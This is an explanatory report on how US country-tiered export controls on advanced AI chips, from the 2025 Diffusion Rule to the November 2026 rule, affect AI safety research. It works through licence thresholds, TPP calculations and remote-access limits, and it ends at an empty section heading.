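# How country-tiered access to advanced AI chips affects safety research around the world

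## Chips, computing power and safety research

Country-tiered access to advanced AI chips is a form of export control in which a buyer's country, or the home country of its parent company, determines whether the buyer can obtain the processors that train and run large AI models. The United States operates the system, since American companies design nearly all of these processors. Its first controls of this kind, in October 2022, dealt with China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, which sorted all countries into three tiers. The government never enforced it and rescinded it in November 2026, in a new rule that took effect on 19 November. The new rule still treats buyers by country, and it also covers companies that use chips over a network without owning them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within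 the US Commerce Department, explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that a foreign state could use this computing power to develop better weapons, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

Safety research, meaning technical work to measure, understand or reduce the dangers of AI models, also uses advanced AI chips. A control aimed at a rival's military might also hold back a university laboratory in São Paulo or a government testing team in Singapore. Whether it does depends on what the chips do, who sells them, what the law covers, and how much of the research needs them.

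### What an advanced chip is

Most advanced AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images for games and design software. An AI model's work consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each multiplication splits into many small calculations that can run at the same time. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that a GPU has thousands of simple processing units for these calculations, which makes it far more efficient at the job than an ordinary computer's central processor. Since 2017 the American company Nvidia has added circuits that only multiply such tables. The first version multiplied two four-by-four tables, completing 64 multiply-and-add steps in one tick of the chip's clock. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips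 from the mid-2000s through 2025 and found that it doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic.

AI companies need this speed both to train models and to run them. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and can occupy thousands of chips for months. Running the trained model, called inference, takes much less computing for each answer but continues for as long as people use the model. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and demand still exceeds supply.

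### Who makes them, and why US law reaches them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks five companies that account for the large majority of the world's AI computing power: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a sponsored infographic, gives their shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same compute. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, so the four American companies supplied about 97% of the total. A sponsored infographic is weak evidence by itself, but its ratio of Huawei's shipments to Nvidia's, about 4.5%, is close to researchers' estimates. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite a figure that puts the 2025 production capacity of Chinese companies like Huawei at 5.3% of Nvidia's, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia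 is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total compute at roughly 4% of Nvidia's.

Software helps keep the market this narrow. Researchers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Del Sozzo and colleagues judge that AMD and Intel have narrowed the gap in hardware without giving most users a reason to switch. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 472 citations of AMD chips and 213 of Huawei's Ascend 910 in research published in 2026, both well up from the year before, but found that most authors who name their hardware still name Nvidia's. A safety researcher who cannot get an Nvidia chip can buy something else but may have to rewrite the tools that colleagues share.

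Factories in Taiwan make many of these chips, but American law still reaches them through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology, software or equipment. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the version for advanced chips keeps its worldwide scope under the November 2026 rule.

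Most people who use advanced chips do not own them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Several of these companies rent out computing power by the hour through the cloud, so a researcher with a credit card and an internet connection can in principle use a chip on another continent.

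### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a stated recipient. US law requires one when the item leaves the United States (an export), when it moves from one foreign country to another (a reexport), and when its user or purpose changes within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). The seller usually applies. For advanced chips, the application must include a purchase order and the total computing performance of the shipment, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally licenses no more than the quantity on that order.

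An export that requires a licence can still go ahead if BIS approves it. BIS may also refuse the application or attach conditions, and its policy can range from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial. Even a successful application takes time and incurs legal fees, which are a greater burden for a small university group than for a cloud company. The regulations also contain licence exceptions, which let a seller ship without applying if the sale meets set conditions.

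US documents from late 2026 refer to the same chips by another name. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order for federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). SI keeps the existing legal definition of AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. When BIS writes of "advanced SI semiconductors", it therefore means ordinary advanced chips, not hardware for "superintelligence" in the usual sense of a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

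### How the law measures a chip

The legal measure of a chip's speed is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, measured in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Datasheets normally include that doubling already, so anyone starting from a datasheet multiplies the advertised speed by the bit length alone. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that speed advantage.

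The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, serves as the usual yardstick. Nvidia lists its main version at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which at least two of every four numbers are zero and the chip skips them. Nvidia describes the technique as doubling the speed, and a footnote in an older datasheet from Nvidia (2024) confirms that the specifications halve without it. The law counts only dense calculations, those without the shortcut. The conversion therefore runs:

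- 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second
- 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

The same chip performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is again 15,832. With 64-bit numbers, which matter more for weather models and physics than for AI, it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of about 4,300. The regulations count the highest value, so an exporter cannot use the 64-bit figure to get under the main single-chip threshold of 4,800.

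Regulators limit the total TPP of whole shipments and data centres. Dividing such a limit by 15,832, the TPP of one H100, converts it to a number of H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), a small-order exception that came with the Diffusion Rule, allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The conversion is less exact for the newest chips because Voronoi's H100-equivalents compare chips at 8 bits, while TPP uses the bit length that gives each chip its highest score. Recent Nvidia chips also run very fast 4-bit arithmetic, so one of them can count as more H100s under the export rules than in Voronoi's figures.

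TPP is a rate, whereas studies of AI often report the total number of operations in a piece of work, in FLOP. An H100 running at its dense 16-bit peak would perform about 8.5 × 10^19 operations in a day, though real programs reach only part of that peak. As Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, TPP also leaves out memory size and the speed at which data moves in and out of memory. Memory limits some kinds of safety research before processing speed does.

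### What safety researchers do and what they need

An evaluator tests what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Evaluators write tasks, such as a set of questions on dangerous chemistry or a simulated office network to break into, then run the model on them many times and score the results. A paid connection to the model is enough for most of this work. The evaluator sends text, the company's own chips produce the answer, and the company charges by the amount of text. Ordinary computers can host the simulated network. But to find out whether a few days of extra training would strip a model of its safeguards, an evaluator needs either the model's weights and chips to train it on, or a company that offers such training as a service. The evaluator also needs the developer's consent to test a version without safeguards or one not yet on sale.

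Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A typical experiment records the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes a sentence, looks for a pattern that tracks some concept or intention, and then alters the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changes. This work usually requires the model's weights, because a paid connection normally returns only the finished text. Researchers outside the AI companies therefore usually need open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and chips with enough memory to run them. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so the weights alone fill most of two chips. Rounding them to 4 bits would fit them on one chip, but the researcher would then be studying a slightly different model. Some methods also train a second network to sort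 the internal numbers into readable features, which requires more compute.

Safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are government bodies that test AI models and carry out or fund safety research. Their government status can help them get things academics rarely get, such as a model before its release or a confidential briefing from its developer. The number of chips an institute needs depends on its work. An institute that mainly tests commercial models can use the developers' APIs, but one that examines open-weight models, or trains its own to try out safety methods, has to buy or rent chips.

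A shortage of chips and a lack of access to models are separate problems. A researcher who pays to use a model remotely relies on chips in another company's data centre, and so depends on that company's terms and on the government that regulates it. If the researcher downloads the model's weights instead, nobody can withdraw the model, but the researcher has to find the hardware to run it.

### A four-step test

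A chip rule reduces safety research in a country only if all four of these statements are true:

1. The rule covers that country.
2. The amount of compute that the research needs exceeds what the rule exempts.
3. Rented compute cannot fill the gap.
4. The work needs that compute at all.

Two laboratories in the same country may face different licensing requirements for advanced chips, because a buyer's ownership can matter as much as its location. The November 2026 rule, for example, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Singapore but exempts sales to companies with an American parent if the exporter reports them.

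Researchers can compare their needs with an exemption by converting the number of H100 chips in their plan into total processing performance (TPP) and checking the result against the legal limit. Exemptions can also depend on the buyer or the purpose. For example, the remote access restrictions in the November 2026 rule do not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users.

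A researcher whose university cannot import chips may still be able to rent them in a foreign data centre. That depends on the rules on remote access, the provider's own checks on customers, the price, and whether the researcher is free to send the data abroad.

Whether the work needs the compute is the hardest of the four questions to settle from documents, because researchers adapt to what they have. A group without a large cluster may study a smaller model or pay for remote access, and still publish a sound paper. Its publication record will not show which experiments the group never tried, so the evidence has to come from what experiments cost and what researchers report giving up.

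Passing all four steps does not prove that a rule did harm. A laboratory that can afford only eight chips loses nothing if its country may import only a thousand, and a cluster is useless without electricity and people who can run it. BIS may also grant the licence, so that the rule causes only a delay. The test also covers only chips, and a company or government can refuse a researcher access to a model regardless of the chip trade.

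## How country tiers decide who may buy advanced chips

Since 2022 the US government has changed three times the list of countries whose buyers need a licence for advanced chips. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the original China controls to a longer list of countries of concern. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered the whole world but was never enforced. The November 2026 rule returned to the 2023 list and added five countries. The repeal of the Diffusion Rule made it harder for a laboratory in Singapore to buy a few dozen chips, and slightly easier for one in Kenya or Poland.

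### The country lists before 2025

US export law sorts countries into lettered groups, and Group D holds the countries of concern. D:1 covers national security, D:4 missile technology and D:5 arms embargoes. China is in all three. In 2025 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were in D:4 but not D:5.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation known as the Diffusion Rule, describes the earlier controls. In October 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement from China to all countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in Groups A:5 or A:6, which list closer partners. It also required a licence for any buyer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a Group D:5 country, so a Chinese company's laboratory in Warsaw needed a licence just as one in Shanghai did.

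The strictest controls cover every chip that reaches the main threshold of 4,800 for total processing performance (TPP). They also cover chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the controls by selling several small, fast chips in place of one large one.

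BIS argued that military and intelligence services in these countries could use even small numbers of chips, so it required a licence starting with the first one. Buyers in countries outside the listed groups, such as Kenya, Poland and Singapore, could order as many as they could pay for.

### What the Diffusion Rule would have done

By January 2025 BIS was also worried about large quantities of chips in countries that were not hostile. Companies there could train models close to the frontier, and the chips or models could then reach China. BIS therefore required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for buyers it trusted and orders it considered too small to matter.

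The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Spain, the Netherlands, Italy, Ireland, Germany, France, Finland, Denmark and Belgium. The others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said it chose these allies because their governments had taken measures against diversion and because it expected their companies to use advanced AI in support of shared security interests. A buyer in the top tier needed no licence if its ultimate parent was also based in the tier, but it had to sign a one-time certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to buyers outside the tier. The tier included ten European Union members and excluded the other 17, including Poland.

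The bottom tier consisted of Macau and the countries in Group D:5, of which the law firm Covington listed 23. Besides China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the group included Iraq, Lebanon, Cambodia, Haiti and eight African countries, such as Sudan and Zimbabwe. BIS kept its presumption of denial for the whole tier and did not extend the exception for small orders to it, so a university in Harare was under the same rules as one in Beijing.

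Every other country was in the middle tier. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, puts their number at more than 120. The Federal Register text sets these limits, mostly for the middle tier, and the last column converts each one to H100s:

| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | H100s (about) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
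| Small-order shipments above which the exporter had to notify BIS | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, for a country that gave the US security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| Approved company, per country, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved company, per country, last quarter of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
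| Approved company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The small-order exception in the first row matters most for most research groups. It let a seller ship without a licence if the buyer certified that the order would not put the buyer over the annual limit. The seller had to send that certificate to BIS within 30 days. According to Covington, these shipments did not count toward the country's cap, so a university could have bought chips even after data centre companies had used up the cap.

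The exception restricted how chips were sold more tightly than how many could be sold. The exporter had to sell directly to the buyer, and the exception did not cover distributors or transfers within a country. A university that buys its servers from a local reseller, as many do, would have had to change supplier or have the seller apply for a licence. Covington takes the "buyer" to mean the ultimate parent that owns the chips. If an education ministry counted as the parent of its state universities, they would have shared one allowance, which would still have let 20 universities buy about 85 H100s each per year.

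A middle-tier buyer needed an ordinary licence to exceed the small-order limit. BIS would presume approval until the licences for that country added up to 790 million TPP, and refuse after that. The licence generally lasted one year. A government that promised to protect the chips could get its country's cap raised by up to 100%.

Approved companies could import chips outside the national caps, so Gayed's description of them as "hard national compute caps" is an overstatement. A company with its headquarters in the top tier could apply for a universal authorisation, a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere outside Group D:5 and Macau. It could place up to 25% of its AI computing power outside the top tier, with no more than 7% in any one of those countries, and an American company had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. A company that owned a million H100s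 could therefore have placed 70,000 of them in one country, more than that country's entire cap.

Companies based in middle-tier countries could apply for a national authorisation, subject to the quarterly limits shown in the table. BIS set those limits to keep each company about 12 months, or one model generation, behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Several approved companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance.

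Both authorisations required a demanding application and strict security, which suited cloud companies and large data centre operators. To buy its own chips, a university would have needed the small-order exception or an ordinary licence, and it would have depended on the approved companies for any chips it rented. The Diffusion Rule therefore formally allowed academic purchases, but a national research cluster of several thousand chips would have needed a licence, and its operator would have competed with commercial buyers for the country's quota of 50,000 chips.

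### From May 2025 to November 2026

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule. That month, after protests from industry and US allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took 18 months, during which the Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations.

The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the paragraph that contained the older licence requirements, so the decision not to enforce the rule raised the question of which older requirements still applied. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity throughout the period about parts of the rule that had only restated earlier BIS guidance. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that, as one consequence, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a seller needs a licence for any buyer whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer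 itself is. It also reported that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a loophole.

Meanwhile, the policy for buyers in China had loosened somewhat. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved to case-by-case review for certain commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 when the user is in China or Macau. The H100 is below that limit. Case-by-case review does not guarantee approval, but it gives an applicant a better chance than a presumption of denial.

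Under the conditions in the Federal Register text, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. The seller may not divert factory capacity from American users, and the recipient must run strict know-your-customer (KYC) checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A cloud company has staff for such checks, but a university department that lets students and visiting researchers log in to its cluster would probably have to set them up from scratch. BIS made this change only for China and Macau, so it did not help universities in Zimbabwe, Iraq or the other Group D:5 countries.

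The Commerce Department also drafted a worldwide permit system whose requirements depended on order size, with steps at 1,000, 100,000 and 200,000 chips. It withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026, before it took effect. The draft is evidence that officials had considered giving order size more weight. Even its lowest step was more than 15 times the size of a 64-chip university order.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

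The November 2026 rule is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the government still accepts comments and may revise it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, but according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. Researchers who want a change may therefore have to persuade more than one agency.

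For chip sales, the rule ends the worldwide licence requirement and restores the earlier one for Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also extends that requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that they present a higher than normal risk of diversion. None of the five is under a US arms embargo, and the Diffusion Rule had placed them all in the middle tier with Poland and Kenya.

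In these five countries the licence requirement covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A Singaporean university therefore cannot avoid it by buying chips already in a distributor's local warehouse or by taking over another laboratory's used machines. On its face, the requirement does not affect chips that a laboratory already owned on 19 November and continues to use for the same purpose.

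Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. According to Gayed, these reports are due monthly, and the first reporting cycle begins on 1 December 2026. An American company's research laboratory in Singapore can therefore receive chips without a licence, but Singapore's national university cannot. BIS based this distinction on the risk of diversion, without considering the buyer's research purpose.

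The Secretary of Commerce may add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. If a laboratory in an unlisted country plans to build up a cluster over several years, it cannot be sure that the same terms will apply to its second order.

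The same rule removes the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights and adds a separate control on data centres. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the new control applies when a data centre supplies more than 12 million TPP to a company based in Macau or a Group D:5 country. BIS's summary of the five-country requirement for chip sales mentions no minimum quantity.

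### Small orders, universities and public research bodies

The November 2026 rule eliminated the small-order exception. Gayed lists it by section number among the eliminated provisions, along with the exception for allies and the approved-company system for data centres. Gayed's investment newsletter, which recommends Nvidia's shares, is a weak source for a point of law, but its account is consistent with Morrison Foerster's, which reports that the rule removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including "a number of license exceptions". The change does not affect countries where buyers need no licence. In the five added countries, a university now needs a licence for quantities that the Diffusion Rule would have let it buy without one.

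Morrison Foerster names one surviving exception from the Diffusion Rule, for companies that develop, manufacture or store chips. It doesn't help safety researchers because, as BIS wrote it in 2025, it forbids any use unrelated to making or storing the chips, including training AI models. It also covers only private buyers, so it excludes government-controlled universities.

An older exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, covers chips that manufacturers do not design or market for data centres, so it includes the fastest gaming cards but not the H100. Before 2025 it applied to Groups D:1 and D:4, and the Diffusion Rule extended it to most of the world. If that extension survived the rule's repeal, a group in Singapore could still import gaming cards for work on small models, but the cards' limited memory would rule out many experiments on large ones.

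The rules do not appear to exempt universities or public research bodies. The Diffusion Rule's exceptions depended on the buyer's country, the size of the order or, for manufacturers, the purpose. The small-order exception did not mention research, but academic buyers benefited from it because they buy little. BIS's summary of the November 2026 rule names only one exclusion from the five-country requirement, for American companies. A university in one of the five countries can therefore expect its supplier to need a licence, unless BIS or a lawyer confirms that a general exception in the export regulations applies.

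### Three universities order 64 chips

Suppose that a university in Singapore, one in Kenya and one in Poland each order 64 H100s, enough for eight servers of the usual eight-chip design. None has an American or Chinese parent. The order comes to:

64 × 15,832 = 1,013,248 TPP

The 64 chips amount to 3.8% of the Diffusion Rule's annual limit for small orders, about 0.13% of the country cap, and less than a third of the 3.2 million TPP above which an exporter had to notify BIS. The result would be much the same with newer chips, since 64 of them would exceed the notification level only if each had a TPP above 50,000.

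| University | Diffusion Rule as written | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No licence if the exporter sells directly and the buyer certifies | No licence in practice | Licence required |
| Kenya | The same | No licence in practice | No licence based on country |
| Poland | The same | No licence in practice | No licence based on country |

The entries for Kenya and Poland in the last column are correct only if neither country has been added to Group D:1 or D:4 since 2025. Suppliers to both countries must still check who owns the buyer and how it will use the chips, as they must for customers in Germany. Poland gains most clearly from the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, which put Polish universities a tier below German ones and required them to sign certificates and stay within an annual limit. They can now buy on the same terms as German universities.

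An order of 2,000 H100s amounts to 31.7 million TPP, which is above the small-order limit, so under the Diffusion Rule all three universities would have needed a licence, with approval presumed until the country's cap was reached. Under the November 2026 rule, the Kenyan and Polish universities need no licence for that order either. The Singaporean university does need one and, as far as BIS's summary shows, would need one even for a single chip.

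The rule on chip sales does not cover Kenya or Poland, so it fails the first step of the four-step test there. If a Kenyan laboratory has no H100s, the reason must be something other than a US licence requirement, such as price or electricity. The rule does cover Singapore, and no exemption applies, so it passes the first two steps. Whether it hinders research there depends on whether the university can rent the chips it cannot readily buy, and whether the work needs that much compute.

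In early December 2026, the five-country requirement was little more than two weeks old, so there was no record yet of how long its licences take or how many BIS refuses. A government institute could plan around a wait of several months, but a doctoral student with a year of funding left might not be able to run the experiment at all.

Singapore's government began to seek better terms before the rule took effect. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that on 16 November the government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it was reviewing the details with US authorities. A day later Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, was in San Francisco, and *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reported that the government wanted "trusted access" to the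 chips. The article's headline describes this as a request for businesses. Universities and safety institutes can ask BIS for similar treatment by commenting publicly on the rule until 19 January 2027.

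## How customer checks limit rented computing power

A Singaporean university that needs a licence to buy 64 H100s can rent the same number from a cloud company without one. The US rules on rented compute restrict customers headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries. Renting also suits research budgets, because an interpretability team that needs 16 chips for three weeks and none for the next two months pays only for the three weeks. But the team still has to pass the provider's know-your-customer (KYC) check.

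### Remote use before November 2026

For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS did not regard renting out a computer as an export. It said so in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS also let foreign customers run software on American servers if they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A company in Shanghai could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could ship to it without a licence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips.

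The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) set out one limit. A seller might need a licence to supply chips to a cloud provider if it knew that the provider would use them to train a model for a party from Group D:5 or Macau, and that the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applied to a data centre that switched its existing chips to such training, and to Americans who supported it. The statement set no minimum quantity. It dealt only with training, so it was unlikely to affect an evaluator who ran tests on a finished model. BIS also forbade sellers to "self-blind", so they could not avoid the rule by not asking questions.

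### The 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a much broader check. Its *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, including those from friendly countries. The rule would have applied to infrastructure as a service, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024) describes as remote access to servers, storage and networks.

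Each provider would have had to write a customer identification programme suited to its risks. American companies that resell cloud services would have needed one too, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). The provider would then have had to verify each foreign customer and keep records. Under the executive order behind this duty, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, those records should contain the customer's name and address, the means and source of payment, an email address and telephone number, and the internet address, date and time of each login. The programme would also have had to include procedures for reporting foreign customers to the Commerce Department.

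The proposal would also have required providers to report any transaction with a foreign person that "could result in the training of a large AI model" useful for cyberattacks. It left the definition of such a model to later rules, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Proposes Rulemaking on Infrastructure as a Service, Artificial Intelligence* explains. Violators would have faced civil or criminal penalties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which called for these reports, had set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations. Even at their 16-bit peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that threshold. Few safety researchers would have triggered a training report, but every foreign researcher who rented from an American cloud company would have gone through the identity check.

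The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members would have borne much of the cost, objected that KYC requirements are burdensome, especially for small businesses, and do little to reduce abuse of cloud services at scale. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. President Trump revoked the October 2023 order in January 2025. Two months later, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted. The November 2026 rule amends the export regulations, so it did not complete the 2024 proposal, which belonged to a different part of the federal code. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department has formally withdrawn the proposal.

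### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or the cloud. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* lists David McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons as the bipartisan sponsors of the Senate version. In early 2026 the bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It will lapse if it has not passed both houses by the end of this Congress in January 2027.

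The Act would matter most for chips inside the United States. The November 2026 rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, none of which takes place when an American company buys chips for a data centre in Virginia and lets a foreign customer log in. A Chinese university could apparently still rent any number of chips there, although the military and weapons controls would continue to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the Act as an attempt to put some foreign use of "U.S.-hosted compute" under export control, and expects it to require more know-your-customer checks.

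Some data centres already had to make such checks as a condition of their chip licences. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) found that the Trump administration was imposing case by case many of the KYC requirements that the Diffusion Rule would have applied generally. For example, the administration promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it announced an authorisation for certain Middle Eastern countries. A researcher who rents from a data centre there may face checks that a provider elsewhere does not make.

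### The 12 million TPP limit

The November 2026 rule limits remote access by controlling chip exports. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the seller knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to customers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Group D:5 or Macau. The rule covers running models as well as training them, so it applies to large evaluations that the 2025 policy statement did not cover. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial that the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register kept for Chinese-owned buyers outside China.

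A data centre can provide at most 757 H100s to these customers without a licence, because each chip has a TPP of 15,832 and the limit is 12 million. Buying 757 at $20,000 each would cost about $15 million. Newer chips use up the limit faster. For example, 200 chips with a TPP of 60,000 each would reach it.

TPP measures speed, so the limit applies to how much hardware a customer uses, not how long they use it. On its face, renting 800 H100s for one afternoon would exceed the limit, while renting 700 for a year would not. This could matter to a research group that wants to finish a large set of tests quickly by running them on many chips at once.

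The calculation is simple for a data centre with one Chinese customer but harder for one with several, because law firms describe the limit differently. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on the total computing power that a data centre provides to "companies" from the listed places, whereas Wiley Rein writes of the computing power provided to "an entity". If the total counts, small customers can exceed the limit together. Forty-seven Chinese laboratories with 16 H100s each would use 752 chips, and a forty-eighth would take the data centre over the limit. The word "aggregate" in the rule supports counting the total, as does Morrison Foerster's advice that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to these customers from the rest.

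BIS counts data centres as one if network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two such sites that each provide 400 H100s to Chinese customers would together exceed the limit, though neither would alone. A large cloud company that connects its sites this way may therefore reach the limit sooner than a small provider with a single building, even if each Chinese customer rents very little.

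The control still applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Frankfurt opens with European customers and later provides 800 H100s to a Chinese company, the change of use requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain it. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to a company that took no part in the original sale. A company also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger foreign-made system, because BIS excluded the usual allowance for small amounts of American content.

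Data centres that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November 2026 (until 17 February 2027) to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". An operator that does not want to apply can instead provide less to these customers. One that provides 800 H100s would have to take back 43. It could take them from its largest customer or close the accounts of three laboratories with 16 chips each, as the rule does not specify which.

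Commercial recommender systems are exempt, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese online shop can therefore rent thousands of chips abroad to recommend products to its customers. BIS mentions no such exemption for safety research in its account of the rule, so a Chinese university would need a licence to rent the same chips to test whether a model assists with cyberattacks.

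### Whether universities and nonprofits count

BIS uses two words for the restricted customers. Its summary of the rule refers to "companies", as does *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). But its description of the operative paragraph refers to "an entity headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" one of the listed places. In ordinary English, a university is an entity but not a company. BIS also uses "entity" for universities elsewhere, since its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements, includes several universities in China.

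The safer reading is that universities and nonprofits count. BIS has not fully settled the question, but a provider that exempted a Chinese university because it is not a business would take a considerable legal risk. The same reading would cover universities in Iraq, Lebanon and Zimbabwe, since those countries are in Group D:5.

The parent test is harder to apply to organizations without shareholders. For an independent nonprofit, the deciding factor is probably where it has its headquarters. The Malaysian campus of a Chinese university would probably count as Chinese, because the institution that controls it is in China. The test, as BIS describes it, does not include the nationality of individual users, so a Chinese doctoral student at a Kenyan university does not make the university a restricted customer.

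The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to find out whether anyone in Group D:5 or Macau owns a share of a customer or controls it, even through another company. This goes further than the licence test. A company in Warsaw with a Chinese minority shareholder may still have its ultimate parent in Poland, but the provider has to find out about the shareholder to be sure. Because a provider cannot tell which customers are restricted until it has asked, it may end up questioning customers everywhere, although the control applies only to those from about two dozen places.

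### Three customers

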